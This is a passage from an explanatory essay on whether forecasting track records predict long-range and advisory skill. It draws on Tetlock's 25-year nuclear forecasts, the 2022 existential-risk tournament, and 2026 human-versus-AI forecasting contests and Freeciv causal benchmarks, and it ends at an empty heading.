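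Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* give this some support. Across 17 tests of AI ability, the research group found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different categories. Even the lower figure is far above the 0.20 among the measures in the 2017 experiment.

Much of the correlation between benchmark scores may come from comparing weak models with strong ones. Similarly, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age, but the correlation nearly disappears among ten-year-olds. Benchmark scores may therefore be much less correlated among the three best AI advisers a client is choosing between. Benchmarks also have answer keys, so their correlations can't show how well a model does on questions without one.

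The puzzles from 2017 wouldn't show whether an AI's forecasting skill carries over to other tasks. Almost any current model can solve the breast cancer problem, which appears in many textbooks, so a correct answer is little evidence of good judgment. Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would rank many AI systems on forecasting and on a quite different kind of advice, graded by experts who didn't know which system wrote it, and then compare the rankings.

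The nearest equivalent for AI is *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), which tests whether an AI's forecasts are consistent with one another. Suppose an AI gives a 50% chance that Congress will tighten chip controls, and a 40% chance that China will retaliate if it does. It should then give a 20% chance to both happening. Across the AI forecasters in the study, results on checks of this kind correlated strongly with Brier scores, which resembles the human result. The checks can be used on questions that won't resolve for decades, but they need clearly defined events, and an AI can pass them all with forecasts that are wrong.

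*WorldReasoner* grades AI forecasters on their reasoning and evidence as well as their answers, which could in principle show whether accurate forecasters also reason better. The researchers treat their model-by-model comparison of correct and incorrect forecasts as exploratory, because few questions remained after they removed those whose answers the models might already have known.

Other studies train a model on one task and test it on another. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that training a model to forecast also improved its calibration on popular benchmarks unrelated to forecasting. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes models trained to judge how likely scientific hypotheses were to be right, given some evidence. In fields they hadn't trained on, the models kept their improved calibration but not their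 improved discrimination (the ability to tell stronger hypotheses from weaker ones), because they lacked the necessary knowledge.

These studies examine how training affects a single model, so they don't directly show how to choose between several. But they suggest one way a good record could mislead. An AI trained on thousands of short-range questions might make suitably cautious forecasts about chip policy in 2035, most of them near 50%, that barely distinguish the more likely outcomes from the less likely ones.

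## Follow-up studies of forecasts made years ahead

The most direct way to learn whether short-range forecasting skill carries over to long-range questions is to ask the same people both kinds and wait for the outcomes. Few researchers have done this, because someone who asks about the next 25 years may retire before the questions resolve, and most funders want results sooner.

In 1988 and 1997, as a sideline to his study of political experts, Philip Tetlock collected forecasts covering the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

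### Nuclear weapons and borders

Thirteen people took part in 1988, including four specialists in nuclear weapons. Thirty-four took part in 1997, including eleven nuclear specialists and nine people who had written about secession, civil war or border disputes. The rest were highly educated generalists. Each group considered 21 countries, such as Iran, Japan and Pakistan, and estimated the chance that each would declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a verifiable test. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about borders, such as whether part of Canada would secede or the border between Russia and Ukraine would move.

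The table gives average Brier scores. Its last two columns show how two simple rules would have done.

| Subject and horizon | Share that happened | Specialists | Generalists | Always "no change" | Always the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
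| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

The base-rate rule had an unfair advantage because it used how often the events actually happened, which nobody could have known in advance. Both groups of people still beat it at 10 and 25 years.

Specialists clearly beat generalists on nuclear weapons. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to test a weapon and 9% to the others, while generalists gave 52% and 13%. Specialists also raised fewer false alarms, with 23% of the events they rated above 50% failing to happen, compared with 45% for generalists. Specialists had no advantage on border changes. They gave an average of 37% to the changes that happened within 25 years, slightly less than the generalists' 41%, and both groups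 gave 14% to the changes that didn't.

Accuracy also fell faster on borders, where the average Brier score rose by about 0.005 a year, compared with 0.002 on nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that accuracy lasts longer where expertise gives an advantage early on. Two subjects are too few to establish that, and judging by the generalists' scores, the subject seems to have mattered more than the expertise. The generalists' nuclear forecasts got worse by only 0.05 between 5 and 25 years ahead, while everybody's border forecasts got worse by 0.09. The score for always giving the base rate worsened by about 0.08 on both subjects, so the difference doesn't seem to come from border questions getting harder more quickly.

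The spread of nuclear weapons may be easier to predict than border changes because engineers understand how to build a bomb, while political scientists know much less about why borders change. One set of forecasts from 1997 came with the explanation that many states could build a bomb but strong forces deterred them, that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers, and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues think that asking a few simple questions might reproduce most of this skill: whether a state has an active weapons program, whether it believes its survival is at stake, whether allies can reassure it, and whether pressure or aid can make it stop.

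Advice on chip controls requires knowledge of both engineering and politics. How soon Chinese firms could make the most advanced chips is partly an engineering question, while how Beijing would retaliate is a political one. A specialist might forecast the engineering better than other people even years ahead, but have no advantage in forecasting the politics.

### What the five-year scores would have shown

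The study compares specialists with generalists and doesn't report whether the individuals who did best at 5 years also did best at 25. The group results look encouraging at first, because they followed the same pattern at every horizon. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear questions, and the two groups did equally well on questions about borders.

The "no change" rule shows how short-term scores can mislead, though. On the five-year nuclear questions, it tied with the specialists and beat the generalists, because only one of the 42 forecasts concerned something that happened within five years. Over 25 years, it did worse than either group. A client with only the five-year scores would have ranked a rule that uses no knowledge of nuclear weapons level with the specialists and above well-informed generalists who later beat it easily.

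The forecasts also overlap. Pakistan's tests in 1998 counted toward the 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts made in 1997, so anyone who predicted them got credit three times. Part of the specialists' lead at 25 years is therefore their lead at 5 years counted again. Scoring the later years separately would avoid this but leave even fewer events to compare, and only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers in the whole period. The statistical test that found a clear advantage for specialists treated 126 combinations of country and horizon as independent, so it overstates the strength of the evidence.

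The 1997 group also forecast whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Specialists put the chance at 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25, while generalists said 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists got better scores. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse than the generalists (0.85 against 0.73, where lower is better). The two groups' estimates for the next 50 and 100 years were almost the same, at about 30% and 40%, so even someone who fully trusted the specialists' record would have no reason to change a forecast for 2097.

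### How the study selected its questions

Tetlock and colleagues deliberately gave the forecasters a reasonable chance of doing well. They chose slow-moving variables, in which 5% to 25% of cases changed over 25 years. Like IARPA in its later tournament, they avoided questions that were too hard, such as who would be president of the United States in 25 years, and too easy, such as whether Iceland would build a bomb. The study therefore shows only that some people did well on questions the researchers thought were neither too hard nor too easy, not how well people forecast long-range events in general.

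They acknowledge its other weaknesses. Long-range forecasts were never a priority in the original project, so Tetlock added them when he could. The samples were small and the measure of expertise was crude. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of 10%, which is too coarse for rare events. Of all their answers, 65% were zero. Critics argue, in the paper's words, that any success came from "posing easy questions in a placid period of history."

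The standard remedy for biased selection is to draw a random sample from all the questions that bear on important debates. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to define that set. They suggest instead that people who believe in long-range forecasting and people who don't should take turns proposing tough but fair questions for each other. That would stop one side from choosing all the easy ones, but it wouldn't add questions like whether a policy was worth its cost, because neither side could score the answers.

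They also project their results further ahead by fitting a curve to the scores at 5, 10 and 25 years. On that curve, nuclear specialists forecasting 100 years ahead would still do better than saying 50% every time, while border forecasters would do no better than that soon after 50 years. Three points are a weak basis for projecting four times as far as the longest period scored, particularly when the study found that accuracy declines at different speeds in different subjects.

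### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

For a larger study, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. They answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some about the next few years and others about threats to humanity by 2100. Participants had incentives to be accurate and to persuade one another.

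The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. All 38 were near-term questions, with a horizon of less than three years. That is shorter than Tetlock's 25 years but longer than the few months that most tournament questions stay open, so the results show how people with excellent records over months perform over a somewhat longer period.

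The superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and chance could easily explain the gap. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. Both a track record and expertise were therefore good ways to find people who forecast better than the public.

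Neither superforecasters nor experts, taken individually, beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, much more than choosing the better group would have, but the median still didn't beat extending the trend.

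The overall scores were similar despite large differences between topics. Participants estimated how likely AI was to reach various scores on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). They also forecast when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

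| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and superforecasters did so by more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Steinhardt, run from 2021 to 2023, in which superforecasters and AI experts also greatly underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark.

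Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, where they overestimated progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

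Superforecasters expected slower change than experts did in both AI and climate technology. That made them less accurate than the experts about AI and more accurate about climate technology. The two groups' overall scores were almost identical, so somebody choosing between them would have learned more from their scores on the relevant subject.

### Near-term accuracy and long-run risk

The organizers had hoped that near-term scores would show whose estimates of long-run risk to trust, but the correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of each risk by 2100 was close to zero. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that near-term accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-run estimates are most credible.

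This doesn't prove that the skill fails to carry over. Suppose the right estimate of some risk is 5%. Accurate forecasters might say 4% or 6%, while less accurate ones say 1% or 9%. Both groups average 5%, so accuracy would not correlate with the estimates, even though the accurate forecasters would be much closer to the truth. Comparing the spread of estimates in each group would help detect this. The 38 questions, many of them on related subjects, are also a noisy measure of skill, so the study could easily have missed a real but moderate connection.

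The near-term questions also poorly distinguished the two sides of the main argument. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. If two advisers agree about 2024 but disagree about 2100, events in 2024 can't show which of them is right about 2100. That would require near-term questions on which they disagree, which the conditional trees project looked for.

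Karger and colleagues think the pattern fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they are unlikely to get an embarrassing score. That is plausible, but someone could also have good reasons to expect a danger to appear late and suddenly, and so make ordinary forecasts about the next three years and alarming ones about the next eighty. The scores so far can't distinguish between these explanations. Four months of discussion didn't settle the question either, and neither side changed its mind much.

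More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. Their topics include global temperature, US spending on computer research and development, and the number of deadly international health emergencies. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Once these questions are answered, researchers will be able to directly compare each person's accuracy over three years and over eight, but they still won't know who was right about 2100.

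### Old forecasts that nobody can score

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to score long-range forecasts that governments and companies had made over previous decades, which would avoid waiting years for new forecasts to resolve. He did this for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and concluded that there was little to learn from the old forecasts.

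Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate they had to be. Another from that year was that general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases would be available in 2000, which could mean one vaccine against all of them or several vaccines in wide use.

Some forecasts are precise but hard to check. One forecast from 1967 was that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. The researchers who checked it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted people from age 15. Another forecast, from 1980, was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. The sources had figures for other years but not for 2000, and the answer also depended on what counts as a city.

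Even when the outcome is clear, these forecasts are often impossible to score fairly. Most of the forecasters gave no probabilities, so nobody can tell whether they were certain or guessing. There is usually no simple rule or poll from the time to compare the forecasts with, so a long list of correct ones may only mean that the questions were easy. Few of the forecasters had much reason to be careful, because nobody planned to check their accuracy.

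*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), which Muehlhauser commissioned, set out to check at least 400 old forecasts systematically and find which methods and subjects produced the best ones. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from it. Among other problems, it treated every forecast as a prediction of roughly when something would first happen, which gave odd results for forecasts that meant something else.

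The forecasts that can be checked this way are mostly about things governments already counted, such as population, fuel efficiency and carbon dioxide. The same selection happens at Open Philanthropy, even though it wants to learn from its forecasts. Muehlhauser writes that most of its forecasts are imprecise, because the factors that matter most to a grant are nearly impossible to state precisely, or doing so would take too many resources. Open Philanthropy therefore can't score many of the forecasts it cares about most.

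Muehlhauser thought Tetlock's work came closest to a good test, but in 2019 hardly any of its long-range results were available. Tetlock had written in 2015 that experts' accuracy declined toward chance by five years out. Accuracy did decline, but less than Muehlhauser had expected from that summary. The 25-year nuclear results have since shown that forecasters had some skill even at that range.

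### Why accuracy can seem to improve with distance

Some public websites have collected predictions for long enough that researchers can compare scores at different time horizons. Rethink Priorities analyzed 47,548 predictions from PredictionBook, a site where hobbyists record their own predictions and can judge the results themselves. Scores improved as the horizon got longer.

| Horizon | Predictions | Average Brier score | Expected score if perfectly calibrated |
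|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

People almost certainly weren't better at seeing five years ahead than five months ahead. Most likely, they asked easier questions about the distant future. The last column, which shows the score people would have expected if their probabilities had been exactly right, is consistent with this. It falls because they gave more extreme probabilities to long-range events. People fell short of this expected score by a little over 0.02 at every horizon, as the gap between the last two columns shows.

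Rethink Priorities suspects an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose easy questions score 0.05 one year ahead and 0.08 five years ahead, and hard ones score 0.20 and 0.24, where lower scores are better. Accuracy falls with distance for both kinds. But if 30% of the one-year questions and 70% of the five-year questions are easy, the average scores are 0.155 and 0.128, and accuracy seems to improve.

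The mix of questions can also make accuracy appear to decline more steeply with longer horizons than it does. Rethink Priorities found that the combined forecast on Metaculus scored 0.151 at horizons within a year and 0.169 in the group with the longest horizons, where lower scores are better. It is unknown how much of that difference comes from the horizon and how much from the choice of questions. In the forum discussion *how feasible is long range forecasting*, a former prediction-market trader points out that questions about whether the sun will still exist would produce near-perfect scores at any horizon, while questions about coin tosses would produce poor ones.

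Even following a single question over time can mislead. Another commenter gives the example of asking whether an earthquake will strike a region within a year. Suppose the chance is 50% at the start. If 11 months pass without an earthquake, the chance that one will strike before the deadline falls to about 6%, and the expected Brier score improves from 0.25 to about 0.05. The score improves because most of the year has passed, even though the forecaster knows no more about earthquakes than before.

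Kokotajlo cites one of the best-known results from the tournament that Tetlock's team won, which is that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. Muehlhauser describes an unpublished report on the tournament's last three years. According to that report, regular forecasters were no better than chance at discriminating between outcomes about 375 days ahead, while superforecasters did substantially better. Superforecasters were also about as good at 375 days as at 125.

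If anything, the regular forecasters in the first comparison should have had an easier task, since they were predicting 200 fewer days ahead, which makes the superforecasters' lead more impressive. However, only a question that stayed open for at least 300 days can have a forecast from 300 days ahead, and most questions closed much sooner. Those that stayed open may have been easier or harder than the rest. Kokotajlo also warns that the result might not hold for other kinds of question, because how long information stays useful depends on the subject, from days for weather to decades for climate.

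Muehlhauser thinks the figures are compatible with superforecasters' accuracy declining "fairly slowly" over longer periods. They are also compatible with a sharp drop after two years, since the tournament had no questions that could have shown one. The best comparison would correlate the short-range and long-range scores of people who have answered many questions at several horizons, after adjusting for difficulty. PredictionBook publishes every individual forecast and has 76 users with more than 100 predictions each, so a small version of this comparison may already be possible.

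### Whether short-range habits fail over decades

*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (Sempere, 2023) raises the possibility that a good short-range record is a bad sign on some long-range questions. Forecasters get most of their feedback from short-range questions, so they may learn that things change more slowly than people expect. That is usually true over a few months but may be false over 20 years. Sempere thinks this is especially hard to correct when forecasters can see that an intuition works but don't know where it came from.

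A forecaster who never expects a disaster can also have the better record for a long time. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance of a catastrophe, such as a pandemic, each year. One forecaster correctly says 2% every year and another says 0%. A decade has an 82% chance of passing without a catastrophe, in which case the forecaster who said 0% will have the better score. Even after 50 years that include one catastrophe, the forecaster who said 2% will be only slightly ahead, with an average Brier score of 0.0196 compared with 0.0200.

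The nuclear forecasts support this part of the objection. Predicting no change was as accurate as the experts' forecasts over 5 years and much less accurate over 25. Participants didn't follow that rule, though. On average, they raised their probabilities by 4 percentage points between the 5-year and 10-year forecasts, and by another 8 points for 25 years. Their 25-year forecasts were about 6 points too high on nuclear weapons and 3 points too low on borders.

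The PredictionBook data count against the idea that people underestimate change over longer periods. Rethink Priorities found that PredictionBook users overestimated how often the things they asked about would happen, and that this bias grew with the horizon. Rough corrections fitted to their forecasts would lower a 50% forecast to about 45% for horizons under a year and to 32% for horizons over five years. These users would have scored better on long-range questions if they had been more inclined to expect nothing to happen. But most of them were hobbyists, not people who had won tournaments by predicting slow change, and they chose their own questions.

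In the 2022 tournament, the same cautious outlook failed within three years on AI and did comparatively well on climate technology. So the danger Sempere describes seems to depend at least as much on how fast a field is changing as on how far ahead the forecast is made. A general track record built mostly on slow-moving subjects doesn't show whether a forecaster will notice that another subject is moving fast.

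Sempere's best evidence may be a disagreement between successful forecasters. Samotsvety, a forecasting group he belongs to, expected AI to bring large changes, while the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were more doubtful. Both groups had strong records on short-range questions, so a client could not have used those records to decide which group to trust.

Rethink Priorities compared the first 50 predictions of the most active PredictionBook users with their last 50 and found almost no change in the average Brier score, but the comparison didn't separate short horizons from long ones. So none of these studies can show whether practice on short-range questions teaches bad long-range habits. One symptom of such habits, raising forecasts too little for longer periods, is easy to check without waiting for outcomes. If a constant risk has a 10% chance of coming true within 5 years, it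 has a 19% chance within 10 years and a 41% chance within 25. Tetlock and colleagues found that most people who started at 10% or more raised their forecasts too little for the longer periods. The nuclear specialists, who were also the most accurate, came closest to the correct figures.

A client could ask an AI adviser the same question at all three horizons. An AI that answers 10%, 12% and 15% may have a good reason to think the danger will fade. If its rationale includes no such reason, the AI has probably failed to adjust for the extra time.

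## How AI forecasters do on different kinds of question

No AI forecaster has been around long enough to have a 25-year score. Most of the evidence on AI comes from contests that last weeks or months, and the best systems caught up with the best human forecasters in those contests during 2026.

### The standings in 2026

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters were more accurate than the best AI model on ForecastBench, with average Brier scores of 0.081 and 0.101 respectively. It projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026. By July 2026, the institute reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If the top system, from Cassi AI, and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap as large as the observed one about 41% of the time.

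Two contests on Metaculus also had people and AIs competing in 2026.

| Contest | Scored questions | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, July | 57 market and 521 data questions for superforecasters | Mostly short | Best AI indistinguishable from superforecasters |
| FutureEval, spring season | 99 | Under five months | Professionals ahead by 1.25 points a question, which could be luck |
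| Metaculus Cup, summer season | About 50 | Four months | AIs first, second and fifth |

The human score in the ForecastBench result comes from superforecasters who answered their questions once, in July 2024. The AIs have been answering newer questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. It acknowledges that this adjustment gets less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, but its objection is fair, because the institute tested individuals making a single forecast, which isn't what a client who hires a team of superforecasters would get.

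The Hindustan Times reports that an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September. The winning bot belonged to Jeffrey Liang, who had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. With only fifty questions, luck can affect the ranking a lot. According to Astral Codex Ten, only two people and two AIs from the spring cup's top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer cup. Telling the Future, a newsletter by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

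FutureEval is the strictest of the three, because Metaculus gave people and bots the same questions and hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It compares the combined forecast of ten professionals with that of the ten best bots. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability), using the probability each group gave to what actually happened. The spring average was −1.25, which is what the bots would score if they always gave the right answer 50% and the professionals always gave it 50.6%. In the second quarter of 2025, the average was −20.03, equivalent to 50% against 61%.

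In May 2026, Metaculus still described the professionals' lead as large. Its newest comparison of the two teams was then about a year old, because the spring questions had not all resolved. For its running leaderboard, Metaculus tested general models such as GPT and Claude without the specialized programs that forecasting companies build around them. It had estimated that these programs were worth nine months of progress in the models themselves. It also distrusted claims of parity based on backtests, such as the one in *AIA Forecaster* (2025).

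A client who buys a single AI adviser gets weaker forecasts than a team of ten bots would give. The best bot on its own scored −4.51 against the professional team. When Metaculus ranked the bots and professionals individually, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot.

### Data, judgment and borrowed prices

Forecasters rank differently on ForecastBench depending on the kind of question. AIs matched superforecasters on questions from data series in May 2026, and by July, 17 AI submissions ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard that counts only those questions. On questions from betting and forecasting sites, only Cassi's system and one anonymous entry ranked above superforecasters. According to the institute, looking up figures and working out base rates helps with data questions, and AIs do both quickly and tirelessly, while market questions more often concern one-off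 events.

FutureEval's results are in the same direction, though the samples are small. The bot team beat the professionals by 3.47 points on 21 numerical questions, but lost by 2.51 points on 63 yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 points on nine multiple-choice questions.

On market questions, ForecastBench shows each forecaster the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. Dominus calculated that submitting this price unchanged would have scored 70.93 in August 2026 on the benchmark's index, where 100 is perfect and always forecasting 50% scores 50. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. Of 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. Only the superforecasters and Cassi's system seemed to beat it, and neither result would remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of entries tested.

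The institute also runs ordinary AI models on the same questions with and without the price. They typically scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, and the lower score is hardly better than always forecasting 50%. Those models lacked the search tools and programs that the top entries use, so a specialized system's score would probably drop less without the price. But nobody has run the same comparison on the specialized systems, and strategic questions rarely have a price.

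Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test that compared an AI system with the market and with superforecasters on US interest rate decisions. The AI only matched the market, and at least one of its rationales included a statement that it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 rate cut, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI had wavered below 90%. One decision is weak evidence, but it illustrates what a client loses if an adviser is mostly skilled at finding out what other people think.

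In FutureEval, the bots came close to matching the professionals, whose forecasts they couldn't see. This makes it less likely that borrowing explains all of the bots' performance, though they could have found market prices elsewhere for some of the questions.

### Business and other subjects

*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) tested several families of models on events after their training data ended, and found that accuracy varied widely with the subject and form of the question. Supplying news articles improved forecasts in some subjects and worsened them in others. The models sometimes gave too much weight to rumors or recent events. They also departed from the question's definitions, which would be a serious fault in an adviser. For example, a model asked how many firms will be added to the Entity List might, after reading enough news, instead answer whether export controls are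 getting tougher.

AI forecasters seem to do best on questions about finance. Preseen's bot beat every human in a Metaculus contest about financial markets. In July, Astral Codex Ten guessed that the best bots were very slightly better than the best humans at forecasting finance and very slightly worse at forecasting everything else.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested something closer to the judgment of an investor or a manager. They showed AI models every pair from a set of 30 crowdfunding ventures, in both orders (870 comparisons), and had them predict which venture would do better. They ranked the ventures by these predictions, and the ranking from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual results. The researchers also recruited 346 managers, whose judgments were less accurate.

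This is good evidence that AI skill extends beyond the usual tournament questions, since people are paid to pick promising ventures. But the sample had only 30 ventures, so the correlation in a larger one might be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. A crowdfunding campaign also ends within weeks, and the public decides the result from much the same pitch that the AI read. Whether a company will still be in business in ten years depends on competitors, managers and luck that no pitch describes.

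### Forecasts of AI progress

Good forecasters have done conspicuously badly on questions about AI itself. In the summer of 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year at only 5%. The Millennium Problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. Forecasters on Metaculus had also given a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer cup while it was under way.

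Events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, so a single miss is weak evidence of bad forecasting. Several misses are stronger evidence, but less so if they share a cause. If the two forecasts of 5% and 15% were independent and correct, the chance of both events happening would be 0.05 × 0.15, or less than 1%. If both depended on whether AI improved unusually fast that year, the chance could be nearly 5%. Some experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten's writer similarly see the whole period from 2022 to 2026 as one big surprise that affected every question about AI, and think forecasters may do better from now on.

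Other experts suspect that the forecasters' method is the problem. Good forecasters usually start from the base rate, which is how often similar things have happened, and adjust a little for what is new. That works better than reasoning from a grand theory in most subjects, but in AI, the theory that more computing power reliably produces more ability has done better than base rates.

The second explanation seems more likely for the 2026 forecasts. People who underestimated AI in 2022 had the excuse of being surprised, but those forecasting in the summer of 2026 had seen four years of such surprises and still gave 5%. This evidence is selective, though, because people who write about this collect forecasters' misses on AI and nobody lists the times they were right. The institute's own projection that AI would reach parity in late 2026 was off by only a few months. It came from extending a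 trend line, which suggests that a simple trend may be a better starting point in this field than a base rate. Settling the matter would require scores on a fixed list of AI questions chosen before anyone knew the answers.

Users can't easily fix this themselves. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten's writer that asking an AI to assume AI will advance quickly only makes it raise all its AI-related estimates, without working out what else would change. This matters for the advice on chip controls because the value of delaying a rival by a year depends on how much AI will improve in that year.

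### What would happen if

Advice is usually about what will happen if someone acts, so it depends on conditional forecasts. Around mid-2025, according to the same essay, the institute found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they partly misunderstood the questions. The essay gives no figures. The institute's experts thought AIs were still worse at this than top superforecasters but expected gradual improvement. They were preparing a new test.

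Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead an official who is deciding whether to tighten chip controls. A forecaster might correctly predict that Chinese labs are more likely to be close behind American ones in 2028 if Washington tightens its controls. That could be true even if the controls slow China down, because Washington is more likely to tighten them when Chinese labs are catching up. The official wants a causal forecast, which compares tightening with not tightening while everything else stays the same.

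An AI could approximate this by making many conditional forecasts. It would list the other factors that matter, such as how far China has already come, and compare cases that differ only in whether the controls were tightened. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person but only somewhat expensive for an AI. At least one company tries something like this. The result is only as good as the list of factors, and nobody can check the result in the real world.

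In a computer game, researchers can see what happens both with and without a particular change. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilizations build cities, trade and fight. The computer plays a game among several civilizations. The forecaster gets a written report of the position at turn 60 and predicts, for example, how many cities a civilization will have at turn 240. To test causal forecasts, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing and continue the game from the altered copy.

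Lee and colleagues tried two changes, giving a civilization 500 gold and switching its government to a republic. All nine models in the pilot made forecasts slightly closer to what happened in the altered game when they were told about the change. A separate check is harder to reconcile with this result. Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score barely moved when the researchers added an empty condition to the question, going from 0.169 to 0.165, but it worsened to 0.360 when the condition was the switch to a republic, so the model was clearly reacting to the change itself. The researchers present these pilots as demonstrations of the method.

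*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger test, with 475 Freeciv worlds and eleven models. The models had to forecast ordinary quantities, infer hidden facts such as how aggressive each civilization was, and predict the effect of changes to the game. Most could tell better than chance whether a change would push a quantity up or down, but they were poor at judging by how much. In the main setting, all eleven would have had smaller errors if they had predicted that the changes did nothing. They typically overreacted, and they altered their forecasts about as much for a trivial change as for an important one.

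The scores published for the eleven models allow a rough estimate of how well skill at one kind of question predicts skill at another. Skill at forecasting quantities correlates at about 0.7 with skill at judging the size of a change's effect, 0.5 with skill at judging its direction, and 0.1 with skill at inferring the civilizations' hidden traits. Without one especially poor model, the correlation for direction falls to about 0.2. GLM-5.3, the best model at forecasting quantities, did slightly worse than chance on the hidden traits. Luck affects these figures, and eleven models is a small sample, but the results suggest that an ordinary forecasting record provides some evidence about an AI's causal judgment and very little about its ability to judge a rival's character.

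Li and colleagues also had four of the models advise another AI that was playing the game. Kimi K3 had the best forecasting scores of the four but gave the worst advice, and plans made with its advice did slightly worse than plans the player had reviewed by itself. Advice from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 improved the player's results. In one game, Opus noticed that the player had mistaken a possible loss for a certain one, and got the player to spend its remaining gold on defending one city, which saved two cities. This experiment is the nearest thing to a direct test of whether better AI forecasters give better advice, but four advisers are too few to establish a rule.

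Freeciv is much simpler than the real world, and its civilizations follow fixed rules, whereas Chinese officials can change their strategy when American officials change theirs. Still, the game seems to measure something relevant, because models' overall scores in Li and colleagues' test correlated at 0.79 to 0.95 with their scores on real forecasting leaderboards, though each comparison covered only four to six models.

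### Longer horizons

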